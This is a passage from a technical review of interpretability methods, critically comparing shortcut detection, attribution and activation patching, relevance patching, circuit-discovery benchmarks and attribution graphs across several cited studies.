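Delzer and Bender (2026) tested the whole procedure under demanding conditions in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. They trained classifiers on nine versions of five image datasets, each with a misleading feature. In one, the task was to recognise smiles, but 98% of the smiling faces had a bold watermark and 98% of the others a faint one. Most versions had only 1,000 images, with as few as ten exceptions to the misleading pattern in a class. The main measure was accuracy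 averaged over the four combinations of class and misleading feature. For the smile classifier it was 51%, close to chance.

SpRAy produced usable labels for five of the nine versions. It did very well when the misleading feature was background brightness and failed completely when it was the gender of the person pictured. For the smile classifier, it put 30 images into one group of exceptions, and six of them belonged there. Sometimes it found a different pattern, such as a black bar across a few microscope images. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so Delzer and Bender outlined the clusters by hand. They doubt that a person who didn't already know the misleading feature could have done this.

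They then gave the labels from SpRAy to four correction methods. Two adjust the network along a direction like v, and two retrain it with more emphasis on the rare groups. Average group accuracy rose in 19 of 20 combinations of method and dataset, with a median gain of about 5 percentage points. Accuracy on the worst group rose in 16 of 20. If the four versions without usable labels count as failures, acting on the trace raised average group accuracy in 19 of 36 cases.

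This is decent evidence that the clusters contain something true, but it isn't a clean test of the trace, because all four methods involved further training and there was no control with random labels to show how much of the gain came from that training. The most consistent method in the study, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, doesn't use traces. It generates images that differ just enough to change the network's answer, then has an expert judge whether the change was legitimate. It raised average group accuracy on eight of the nine versions. However, it had an advantage, because the "expert" was another network trained on unbiased data, and Bender helped develop the method.

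### Failures of real language models

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (a different team from the one that planted features in training data) ask whether developers can use a trace to find out why a language model got something wrong. They collected failures of small Qwen3 models on benchmarks for instruction following, mathematics, coding and agentic tasks. For each failure, they looked for the first wrong token and an alternative that would have steered the model back toward a correct response. They found a usable pair for only 17% to 41% of failures, depending on the benchmark, and used AttnLRP to trace the difference between the two tokens' raw scores.

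To check the traces, they took 60 failures at random and masked the tokens that most favoured the error, one after another, until the model stopped preferring the wrong token:

| Method | Tokens masked on average | Failures where the model switched |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 1.7 | 100% |
| CP-LRP | 2.0 | 100% |
| plain gradient | 3.7 | 96.7% |

This is the most direct success for a trace among the removal tests, since the predicted effect occurred in all 60 cases. Finding two tokens that change the outcome is impressive in a prompt of thousands, but less so on the instruction-following benchmark, where prompts average only 54 tokens. The test doesn't compare the trace with a random order, a perturbation method, or the simple approach of masking the last few tokens before the error. That last comparison is an obvious one to include because a model's next word often depends heavily on the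 words just before it. The model may also stop producing the wrong token without producing the right one.

The masking test also provides little evidence about the most common diagnosis in the study, that the model gave too little weight to a relevant word. In one case, the smallest model was asked for a travel plan in the style of Shakespeare without any commas, and wrote a comma after seven words. The researchers attribute this to the low weight of the word "commas" in the trace. Masking the top-ranked tokens can't confirm that. A better test would be to strengthen the neglected instruction and check whether the error goes away.

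They use the same case to argue that the gradient is less faithful, because it highlights "Japan" and "Shakespearean" while both versions of LRP highlight the instruction about commas. But the model ignored that instruction, so the gradient may be describing the model accurately, and the LRP heatmaps may be wrong even though they look sensible to a reader.

The researchers closely examined 57 failures, and in 23 of them they found no clue to the cause in the input tokens' scores. Mathematical errors were the hardest to explain from the scores, such as when a model wrote the wrong digit after a calculation with powers. Deciding what counted as a clue also required human judgment, and two annotators agreed on only 47% to 71% of cases, depending on the benchmark, before they discussed their criteria.

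## Experiments that intervene on components of language models

Deleting words from a prompt can show which words an answer depends on, but not which parts of the model use them. Activation patching tests the parts directly by replacing one activation and rerunning the model. Researchers who use this method treat the intervention as the standard and the backward pass as an approximation that takes less compute. Sankarapu and colleagues instead rank the backward pass above the intervention.

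### Patching one activation

The method needs two prompts. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) uses a pair from the indirect-object task, in which a model has to name the person who receives something. The original prompt is "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to", and the right continuation is "Jessica". The second prompt replaces the second "Michael" with "Ashley", so "Michael" becomes a good continuation too.

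Let the metric be the model's raw score for "Jessica" minus its raw score for "Michael", and suppose it is 3 on the original prompt. The researcher runs the second prompt and saves the output of one attention head. Then the researcher runs the original prompt again, but replaces that head's output with the saved one. If the metric falls to 1, the head's effect is 1 − 3 = −2. In general, for a component n, an original prompt x and a second prompt x′,

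effect of n = L(M(x | do(n ← n(x′)))) − L(M(x))

where M is the model and L the metric. This is an intervention in Pearl's sense, and the result is exact for this pair of prompts.

Replacing an activation with one from a second prompt, as above, is called interchange ablation in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026). It distinguishes this from zero ablation, which sets the activation to 0, and mean ablation, which sets it to its average over a dataset.

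The computation required limits these experiments, because every component needs its own run. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters.

### The backward pass as the approximation

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, estimates all these effects together. Let a be a component's activation on the original prompt and a′ its activation on the second one. Write M(a) for the metric as a function of this activation, with the rest of the original run unchanged. The exact effect is M(a′) − M(a). Taylor's theorem approximates the first term near a:

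M(a′) ≈ M(a) + g · (a′ − a)

where g is the gradient of the metric at a. Subtracting M(a) leaves the estimate

estimated effect = g · (a′ − a)

A single backward pass produces g for every component, so two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate every effect.

When attribution patching replaces an activation a with 0, it estimates the effect as −g · a, where g is the gradient of the output with respect to a. In a ReLU network, this equals the relevance given by the 0-rule, the simplest rule for tracing relevance backward, with the sign reversed.

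Kramár and colleagues rank components by estimated effect and then patch the highest-ranked ones. This quickly reveals components whose effects were overestimated, but it can miss components whose estimated effects were near zero. On Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, attribution patching located the important components with less computation than any alternative they tried, including patching random groups of components. The backward pass is therefore very useful here for predicting which components matter, but researchers still check those predictions by patching.

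Attribution patching's estimates can be far from the real effect sizes. Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores the connections between components instead of the components themselves. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compares these scores with the effects of actual patching and reports that the two are only weakly related (R² = 0.27), with estimates about twice as large as the real effects. The ranking can still help, since EAP recovers many of the components that researchers had earlier found by hand.

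### Saturation, cancellation and curvature

Attribution patching relies on the gradient, so it can misjudge the effect of a patch where a function has levelled off. The attention head from earlier has values of 10 for token A and 0 for token B. Raw scores of 6.9 and 0 give A a weight of 0.999, so the head's output is 9.99. If patching changes A's raw score to 0, both weights become 0.5 and the output falls by 4.99. Attribution patching estimates a fall of only 0.07, because the softmax is almost flat when A's raw score is 6.9.

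Kramár and colleagues fix this by recomputing the attention weights exactly for each patched query or key, and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. In the example, this gives the correct value of 4.99. Doing this for all queries and keys together takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

When a component's direct effect on the output nearly cancels its indirect effect through later layers, a small error in the gradient estimate can also hide the component. Suppose the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is −0.9, for a total of 0.1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by a tenth, the estimated total is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, and the component drops far down the ranking. Kramár and colleagues address this with GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute estimates.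 Blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect leaves the direct effect of 1. Their improved method, AtP*, combines GradDrop with the attention repair.

EAP-IG combines edge attribution patching with Integrated Gradients. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) introduced it for cases where the gradient at the original prompt is zero. It replaces that gradient with an average over m points on the straight line between the two prompts' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent their tokens:

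estimated effect = (a′ − a) · (1/m) · the sum of the gradients at the m points

In the saturated head, averaging gradients over enough points recovers nearly all of the 4.99 fall. But EAP-IG moves the entire input along the line, while patching changes one component. In the network y = h1 − h2, suppose the original input is (1, 1) and the second is (0, 0). Patching x1 alone has an effect of 0, and plain attribution patching correctly estimates 0. EAP-IG estimates −0.5 because it averages gradients over points where x2 has changed too.

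Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, studied the size of these errors in general. They write δ for a′ − a and extend the Taylor approximation by one term:

effect = g · δ + ½ · δᵀHδ + a remainder

H contains the second derivatives of the metric, which measure how the gradient changes as the component's activation changes. Most of the error in the estimates came from the layers after the patched component, not from the component's own activation function. The curvature of the whole path to the output was 2 to 66 times the local curvature of the activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimates with the local curvature made them worse than leaving them uncorrected.

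The extra term costs one more backward pass. For larger changes, Zhang and Wang split δ into several steps and correct each one. They measured the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. These are five of their 14 combinations of model and task:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected in one step | Corrected in five steps |
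|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Pythia-410M, factual recall | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% |

Plain attribution patching had errors of 15% to 22% on the indirect-object task and 42% to 69% on factual recall. Success on the indirect-object task, the field's most popular test case, is therefore weak evidence that the method works on other tasks. Even on that task, estimates for single components can be badly wrong. One attention head in GPT-2 that detects repeated words ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated the effect by a factor of 4.4.

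### Normalisation and relevance patching

Normalisation layers cause another failure, and LRP already has a rule for them. In the earlier RMSNorm example, replacing the 3 in the pair (3, 1) with 0 changes the output from (1.34, 0.45) to (0, 1.41). The gradient and the LRP rule, which holds the divisor constant, predict these changes as follows:

| Output | True change | Gradient's estimate | LRP rule's estimate |
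|---|---|---|---|
| first number | −1.34 | −0.13 | −1.34 |
| second number | +0.97 | +0.40 | 0 |

The rule gives the exact effect for the first number, where the gradient misses nine tenths of it. The rule captures none of the change in the second number. Whether it helps overall depends on which kind of effect dominates in a real model.

*RelP* tests this. It introduces relevance patching, which keeps the formula of attribution patching but replaces the gradient with a propagation coefficient ρ from LRP:

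estimated effect = ρ · (a′ − a)

The coefficient ρ is a component's relevance divided by its activation. In a plain ReLU network without normalisation, the rules used in the experiments make ρ equal to the gradient, so relevance patching gives the same estimates as attribution patching. Any improvement over attribution patching must therefore come from how LRP treats normalisation, smooth activation functions and gates.

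The researchers built 100 pairs of prompts for the indirect-object task, swapping the subject and the indirect object within each pair. They patched the outputs of attention layers, the outputs of MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks, and the residual stream, the running sum to which all these layers add their outputs. Then they correlated both kinds of estimate with the measured effects. Each cell gives the correlation for attribution patching, followed by that for relevance patching:

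| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.67 → 0.88 | 0.96 → 0.98 | 0.55 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.73 → 0.90 | 0.98 → 0.99 | 0.51 → 0.97 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 → 0.87 | 0.88 → 0.90 | 0.50 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.68 → 0.92 | 0.93 → 0.97 | 0.72 → 0.98 |
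| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |

Relevance patching did better than attribution patching in 23 of 24 comparisons. The largest gain was for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, where the score rose from 0.006 to 0.956. Gains for attention outputs were mostly small, partly because attribution patching already did well there.

This is the best evidence so far that an LRP-style backward pass can predict the effects of interventions inside a network. It satisfies a form of reading (b), since the researchers state which variable they set and to what value. But a correlation would still be 1 if every estimate were twice the true effect, so it doesn't show that the estimates match the effects in size, as Madsen and colleagues require. All 24 comparisons also use one task with a few sentence templates. The weakest results come from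 Qwen2-7B, the largest model, where the estimates account for only 30% to 39% of the variation in the effects. A single model isn't enough to show that size is the cause, but the weak results matter because most users care about models at least that large.

The experiment shows that LRP's coefficients outperform a plain gradient, but it didn't compare them with corrected gradients such as AtP* or Zhang and Wang's.

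Relevance patching also lacks two advantages that Sankarapu and colleagues claim for backward tracing. It needs a second prompt to supply a′, and someone has to choose the rules for each architecture. The researchers who tested relevance patching added the half-rule for Qwen2 and Gemma2, which have gates, and left out the rule that holds attention weights constant. The only way to know whether these choices work is to compare the estimates with the results of patching.

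A smaller experiment looked for a circuit behind subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M. Its units were features that an auxiliary network, called a sparse autoencoder, had extracted from the activations. The researchers measured faithfulness as

(L(circuit) − L(nothing)) / (L(full model) − L(nothing))

where L(circuit) is the metric when everything outside the circuit takes its average value, and L(nothing) is the metric when the whole model does. Relevance patching matched Integrated Gradients with ten steps, at a fraction of the cost. About 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance.

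### Two methods, different circuits

If EAP-IG and relevance patching both approximate the same interventions, they should select mostly the same components. Li and Subramani (2026) compared the two methods in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, using six tasks and five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The tasks were addition, Boolean logic, indirect objects, a question about the colours of objects, and two sets of science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of components with the highest scores. A task's circuit contains the components selected for at least half of the examples.

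The two methods' scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. Li and Subramani measured the overlap of two circuits as the number of components in both divided by the number in either. When the units were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, the two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56, so changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. If each circuit had 20 components, these overlaps would mean 7 or 8 shared components between methods and 14 between tasks.

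To test necessity, Li and Subramani set a whole circuit to zero and compared the model's accuracy with its accuracy after they had removed a random control set of the same size:

necessity = (accuracy without the control set − accuracy without the circuit) / original accuracy

Their specificity gap measures how much more it hurts performance to remove a task's own circuit than to remove other tasks' circuits, in percentage points. They repeated all the experiments with individual MLP neurons as the units. In the table, reuse is the typical share of one example's selected units that belongs to the task's circuit.

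| Method and unit | Necessity | Specificity gap | Reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, heads and MLP blocks | 0.56 | 0.7 | 88.6% |
| RelP, heads and MLP blocks | 0.11 | 5.4 | 78.4% |
| EAP-IG, neurons | 0.49 | 29.4 | 3.9% |
| RelP, neurons | 0.50 | 26.8 | 4.5% |

When applied to heads and blocks, relevance patching barely passes the necessity test. This doesn't refute the high correlations reported in *RelP*, partly because Li and Subramani used different rules, which hold the attention weights constant.

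EAP-IG's 0.56 is also less impressive than it looks. Its circuit for addition in Llama-3.2-3B contains all 28 MLP blocks. Li and Subramani designed the control to have the same types of component as the circuit, but a control drawn from the rest of this model can't contain any MLP blocks. Removing every MLP block would probably ruin most tasks, which also explains the specificity gap of 0.7 points. In the same model, the circuits for all six tasks share 17 components, and 14 of these are MLP blocks.

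The neuron results are harder to dismiss. Both methods find circuits that are about equally necessary, and removing a circuit hurts performance on its own task much more than on other tasks. Yet the two circuits for a task have an overlap of only 0.16, so circuits of equal size would share about 28% of their neurons.

Two methods can select different components and both pass a test of necessity, because more than one set of components can be necessary. Suppose three components form a chain, with A feeding B, B feeding C, and C producing the answer. Removing any one of them destroys the answer, so a method that selected only A and a method that selected only C would both pass. A set can also pass because of a few important members, even if the rest contribute nothing. Tests of sufficiency don't identify a unique set either. Cirillo and colleagues took a sound classifier that had recognised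 rain and patched in activations from a recording of a vacuum cleaner. Patching any one of the first three feed-forward modules was enough to change the answer to "vacuum cleaner".

Passing a necessity test therefore shows only that removing a circuit does more damage than removing a random set of components. It doesn't show that the circuit contains all the components responsible, so engineers who edit only one method's circuit may leave much of the mechanism untouched. Removing the neurons that both methods select, and then separately removing those unique to each method, would show which of these groups the model's behavior depends on.

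Averaging over a task can also hide what matters in a single decision. Li and Subramani removed 256 features that most indirect-object examples share in Gemma-2-2B, and the model still answered every example correctly. When they instead removed each example's own highest-scoring features, the log-probability of the right name fell by at least 12, so its probability fell by a factor of more than 160,000. They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between examples. This result supports explaining decisions one at a time, as backward tracing does.

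### Problems with the standard

As with changes to inputs, the effects that activation patching measures are exact but depend on the replacement. In the example network at (1, 1), h1 is 2 and y is 1. Patching h1 while h2 stays at 1 gives:

| Source of the new h1 | New h1 | y | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| input (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| input (0, 0), or zero ablation | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| input (2, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
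| average over the four inputs of 0s and 1s | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Similarly, patching a component has no effect if its activation is the same in both prompts, even if the model couldn't answer without it. For example, a component that only detects that somebody is giving something away would have the same activation in the sentences about Michael and Ashley. The activation of a component that only detects a repeated name would change when "Ashley" replaces "Michael", but not when two names swap places, as in *RelP*. An effect of zero therefore means that the component doesn't carry the difference between these two prompts, though it may still contribute to the answer.

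Zero and mean ablation gave mostly similar results in Li and Subramani's study. For heads and blocks, the accuracy drops under the two kinds of ablation had a correlation of 0.97 with both EAP-IG and relevance patching. For neurons, the correlation was 0.86 with EAP-IG and 0.80 with relevance patching. Average necessity hardly changed, though it fell from almost 0.5 to below 0.4 for relevance patching's neuron circuits in the two Llama models. These comparisons use the accuracy of whole circuits, so the effects of single components could still differ more.

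A deeper difficulty arises when other components compensate for the one removed. Consider a main unit m and a backup unit b:

b = ReLU(0.9 − m)
y = m + b

When m is 1, b is 0 and y is 1. Setting m to 0 switches the backup on, so y falls only to 0.9. Patching gives m an effect of −0.1, but the 0-rule gives it a relevance of 1, the whole output. Judged against the patching effect, that relevance is ten times too large. Yet m did produce the output on this run, and b contributed nothing, so this is again Hall's distinction between production and dependence.

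The trace's result also corresponds to an intervention. Setting m to 0 while holding b at its original value of 0 lowers y by 1. This is the direct effect of m, whereas ordinary patching measures the total effect. A defender of backward tracing can therefore argue that some disagreements with patching aren't errors, but must then specify that they are estimating the direct effect, and checking that effect takes another intervention. This argument doesn't cover traces in general, because a trace of a deep network mixes direct and indirect routes.

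Kramár and colleagues found something similar in a real model, Pythia-12B, when they examined the neurons that GradDrop had rescued. For two of them, the direct effects were 5 and 12 times the total effects, because changes in later layers offset most of the direct effect. This doesn't show that those layers serve as backups. It also isn't typical, since the median ratio of direct to total effect was 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect. Kramár and colleagues also warn that patching often disagrees significantly with other measures of a component's importance, citing 2023 work by Thomas McGrath and colleagues.

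### The benchmark's ranking

*MIB* (2025), short for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, sets common tests for methods that locate circuits. A method scores the components or connections of a model, and the benchmark builds circuits of several sizes from those with the highest scores. It then measures each circuit's faithfulness when activations from another prompt replace those outside the circuit. One metric, CPR, is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, so higher is better. Another, CMD, measures how far the circuits' behaviour is from the full model's, so lower is better.

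In the original comparison, attribution methods (including attribution patching and its variants) and mask optimisation performed best. Mask optimisation trains a set of switches to find components that preserve the behaviour while the others are off.

The organisers then ran a competition, in which entries did particularly well when they combined several methods or filtered out components with unstable effects, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025). *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) describes the entry with the lowest CMD and the highest CPR on both the public and the private leaderboard. It averages the backward estimates from several variants of EAP and uses attribution scores as the starting point for edge pruning, a form of mask optimisation that repeatedly switches connections off. The leaderboard has stayed open, so later entries can change this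 order.

The ranking depends on what the benchmark measures. Researchers often judge a circuit by the KL divergence, a measure of how far its output probabilities are from the full model's. *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out that an attribution method that also uses KL divergence as its metric directly optimises the quantity used to judge the circuit. This is a sensible way to find circuits that score well, but it makes the score less independent as evidence.

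A method can also suit this kind of test but estimate single effects poorly. GIM, which corrects gradients for the way the softmax redistributes attention, targets the benchmark's measures for connections. When Zhang and Wang compared its estimates with the results of patching one component at a time, it had larger errors than plain attribution patching in 12 of 13 cases.

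## Tracing whole pathways and testing them

A ranking of inputs or components leaves out the routes between them. In the example network at (1, 1), the routes from x1 through h1 and h2 cancel, so the 0-rule gives x1 a score of 0, the same as an input with no connection to the output. Finding out how a network reached a decision requires tracing the routes separately and then testing whether the network uses them.

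### Critical paths in image classifiers

One way to select a critical path is to prune as many units as possible from the network without changing the output much. Another is to keep the units that contributed most to the output.

Pruning can select a path that the network didn't use. In the earlier network, y = m + b, where m is the main unit and b = ReLU(0.9 − m) is the backup. On a run where m is 1, b is 0 and y is 1. A pruning program that has to keep y at 0.9 or more with a single unit can remove b, which leaves y at 1. But it can also remove m, which switches b on and gives y = 0.9. The path through b then passes the test, although b was off in the original run.

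Selecting by contribution avoids this mistake because b contributed nothing. But the selection is only as accurate as the rule that measures contributions. The z-plus rule, for example, would wrongly leave h2 out of the path at (1, 1).

*Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks* selects paths by intervention. To find the path for the digit 3 in LeNet, a small classifier of handwritten digits, the procedure starts at the output unit for 3. It cuts the connection from one unit in the layer below, runs the network on many pictures of a 3, and measures how much the score for 3 changes. It repeats this for every unit in that layer, then uses a t-test to keep the units whose average effect differs from zero at the 5% level. A kept unit counts as critical if cutting its connection lowers the score and harmful if cutting it raises the score. The critical units become the targets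 for the next layer down, where the procedure cuts each unit's connections to all of them at once. It continues this way, layer by layer, down to the input.

The selected paths barely changed when the researchers repeated the procedure 1,000 times on four larger classifiers, weakening the connections by random amounts instead of cutting them. Of the units that ever appeared on a path, 98% to 100% appeared every time.

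Stable results can still contain systematic errors. If either of two units is enough to produce the score, cutting just one changes nothing, so the test drops both, along with anything that feeds only those two. The test can also keep units that hardly matter, because even a tiny effect becomes statistically significant with enough pictures. And the path describes a whole class, so it may not be the one the network follows for a particular picture.

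### How to build an attribution graph

Cutting connections one at a time takes too long in a large language model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses backward passes to draw a graph of how a model produced one token, and interventions to check parts of the graph. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, study a small 18-layer model and the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

They begin by replacing neurons with units that are easier to interpret, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A transcoder is an auxiliary network that takes the input of an MLP block and predicts its output. It has far more units than the block, called features, but training pushes it to use only a few at a time. In the cross-layer version, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

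a(l) = JumpReLU(W_enc(l) · x(l))

ŷ(l) = the sum over l′ ≤ l of W_dec(l′→l) · a(l′)

Here x(l) is the residual stream at layer l, a(l) is the activations of the features there, and ŷ(l) is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training minimises the squared error of the predictions plus a penalty on active features. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.

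Putting the transcoder in place of every MLP block produces a replacement model. For the small model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. (The researchers left out prompts that the original got wrong or answered with more than 80% confidence.)

A replacement model whose output differs from the original's half the time is a poor basis for explaining a decision, so Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt. They add an error node at each MLP block to supply whatever the transcoder missed. They also fix the attention weights and the divisors in the normalisation layers at their values for that prompt. The local model's activations and output then match the original's exactly, and its only remaining nonlinear steps are the features' activation functions.

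The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

edge = a_s · w(s→t)

where a_s is the source's activation and w(s→t) is how much t's total input changes per unit of a_s when everything nonlinear in between stays constant. A backward pass from t computes this for all earlier features. This is the arithmetic of the 0-rule, and Ali and colleagues froze attention and normalisation in the same way. An attribution graph is therefore a kind of backward relevance tracing, applied to the local replacement model instead of the original network.

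The edges into a feature account for its total input before the activation function. At (1, 1), for example, the two inputs to h2 have edges of 1 each. Removing both lowers h2's total input by 2, as the edges imply, but h2 itself falls only from 1 to 0.

A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it. They keep the nodes with the most direct or indirect influence on the output, which typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and loses a fifth of the behaviour explained. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *SCAN*, give a formula for the total influence along routes of every length. If A is the matrix of edge scores, A² covers routes with two steps, A³ those with three, and the total is

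B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix.

This works only if each edge is a share of its target's total input. Suppose u = 1, w = 10u and v = 0.1w, so w is 10 and v is 1. The edge from u to w is 10 and the edge from w to v is 1, so the calculated influence of u on v is 10. But removing u lowers v by only 1. Dividing each edge by the total input to its target makes both edges, and their product, equal to 1. Liu and colleagues' software may rescale the scores first, because they assume that A has a norm below 1 and these raw scores violate that assumption.

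### How Claude adds 36 and 59

One of Ameisen and colleagues' graphs shows several parallel routes by which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=". In one route, features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 feed a feature for "something ending in 6 plus something ending in 9", which feeds features for sums ending in 5. Other routes combine the approximate sizes of the two numbers into a rough estimate of the sum, near 92. Together, the routes activate a feature for sums ending in 95.

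The intermediate "6 plus 9" feature is mathematically necessary. A feature's total input is a constant plus one amount for each number. Suppose a single feature responded to every sum of 5, such as 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Its total inputs for these two problems would add up to the same amount as its total inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the first two are positive, at least one of the other two must be positive, so the feature would also respond to a sum of 4 or 6.

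To check the graph, the researchers reversed the sign of a group of features, injected the change into the real model, and recorded what happened to later features and the answer:

| Features reversed | Result |
|---|---|
| numbers ending in 6 | last-digit route suppressed, answer 98 |
| numbers ending in 9 | last-digit route suppressed, answer 91 |
| approximate size of either number | size route suppressed, last-digit route intact |
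| "6 plus 9" | answers spread over a range of 5 |

The graph predicted that the routes were separate, and the interventions confirmed it. The graph was much less useful for predicting the wrong answers. For example, 98 could be explained by the model adding 9 to itself, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. By the same reasoning, reversing the features for 9 should give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues advise skepticism about such numerology.

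The strength of the interventions also limits what they establish. Reversing a feature changes it by twice as much as removing it. In a similar experiment with an acronym, the researchers chose, for each intervention, the range of layers that suppressed the answer most. These choices make effects easier to see, but they provide little evidence about whether an edge has the right size. The researchers claim only that the results are "generally qualitatively consistent" with the graphs, with some deviations.

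The acronym experiment also exposed a gap in the graph. The small model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph contained separate routes from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to the three letters, but "National" had almost no influence on the output. The researchers suspect that "National" mainly affects the attention weights, which the graph treats as given. Their interventions also hold these weights fixed, so they can't detect this influence either.

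A person also has to group and name the features, and some are hard to name. In a graph for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one feature in the group for Michael Jordan responds more strongly to the word "synergy".

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says that attribution graphs "(partially)" reveal the steps a model took, which seems fair. According to Neuronpedia, a website that hosts such graphs, researchers from five organisations have since replicated and extended the work.

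### Exact edges in a fitted model

*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, which predates Anthropic's paper, claimed that inserting trained modules makes a model's computation graph strictly linear, so that finding each node's causal effect requires no linear approximation. Sankarapu and colleagues make much the same claim for DLBacktrace when they contrast it with approximate methods. The first claim is true of the model with the modules inserted, but those modules are approximations, fitted to imitate the original. Because it relies on a fitted approximation, an attribution graph is closer to LIME than to LRP in this respect.

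Error nodes make up the difference only for the original run. If an MLP block outputs 5 and the active features add up to 4, the error node supplies the missing 1. If an intervention earlier in the model changes the block's input, the transcoder will probably miss by a different amount, but the graph keeps the error at 1. Error nodes also have no incoming edges, so a trace that reaches one stops there. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which is reliable only near the chosen point.

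A transcoder can get the mechanism wrong even when it reproduces the output exactly. Suppose it imitated h1 − h2 with the equivalent network from earlier, y = 1 − k. At (1, 1), the graph would contain one inactive feature, k, while the real network has two active units that partly cancel. Changing the inputs wouldn't reveal the difference as long as they stay at zero or more. Changing k and injecting the result into the real output wouldn't either, because the intervention bypasses h1 and h2. This may not matter to someone who wants to know what information passes between layers, but an engineer who wants to edit h2 wouldn't find it in the graph.

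Liu and colleagues define an edge as the change in the target when the source is removed, which is an intervention. But they estimate that change with the same approximation as attribution patching, the gradient times the source's activation. They use the graph to choose which features to retrain when a fact changes, and they report that models keep their general abilities after 3,000 such edits. This is useful, but it shows that the selected features can produce the new answer, not necessarily that they produced the old one.

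In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) tested their graphs more strictly. They applied transcoders to FLUX.1, a model that generates images from text in several steps. In ten of their experiments, annotators compared images with and without an intervention, without knowing which was which. In one experiment, they tried to correct a colour prior, a tendency to give an object its typical colour. With the same intervention budget, intervening on features from the graph corrected the colour more often than intervening on the target feature alone. It also destroyed the object less often than intervening on features chosen because they were active at the same time. The graph therefore contained information about effects that simultaneous activity didn't provide.

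Each of these graphs explains a single feature at one position and one step of the image's generation, and computing it takes up to 1,000 backward passes, or about 40 minutes on a high-end GPU. Mazur and colleagues chose their case studies by looking through about 2,000 features and 150 graphs. They say they kept a graph if it suggested a testable hypothesis, whether or not the intervention later worked. This rule is sensible, but interventions may still work more often on the chosen graphs than on a typical one.

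### Graphs of the network's own neurons

In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the model's own MLP neurons as nodes instead of transcoder features. They cite their earlier paper, which found that circuits of neurons were about as sparse as circuits of learned features. If that holds generally, it removes one of the main reasons for fitting transcoders.

They trace relevance with the rules from *RelP*, which predicted patching effects well on one task. The forward pass stays as it was, and the backward pass follows the identity rule for activation functions, the half-rule for products, and the rule that holds attention weights constant. Each neuron's score is

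score = m · ∂(target)/∂m

where m is its activation and the target is the sum of the model's five highest output scores. The graph keeps neurons that score at least 0.5% of the target. Edges between neurons use the same formula with the later neuron as the target, while the MLP blocks in between stay frozen.

Arora and colleagues call the result a locally linear replacement model. This model was not trained to imitate anything, and all its nodes exist in the original model, so it comes closer to the nativeness that Madsen and colleagues ask for. But its edges are exact only under the modified backward rules. For instance, the half-rule gives each factor in a product half the credit, although removing either factor would remove the whole product.

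ADAG also automates the grouping and naming. It clusters neurons that receive relevance from similar tokens and affect similar outputs, then has language models write descriptions and score them. Arora and colleagues tested it on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Earlier graphs suggested that models first recall the state and then its capital. To test each cluster, the researchers set all its neurons to zero:

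| Cluster removed | Most likely answers |
|---|---|
| most clusters | Austin, about 96% |
| "capital city first token" | Texas, 93.4% |
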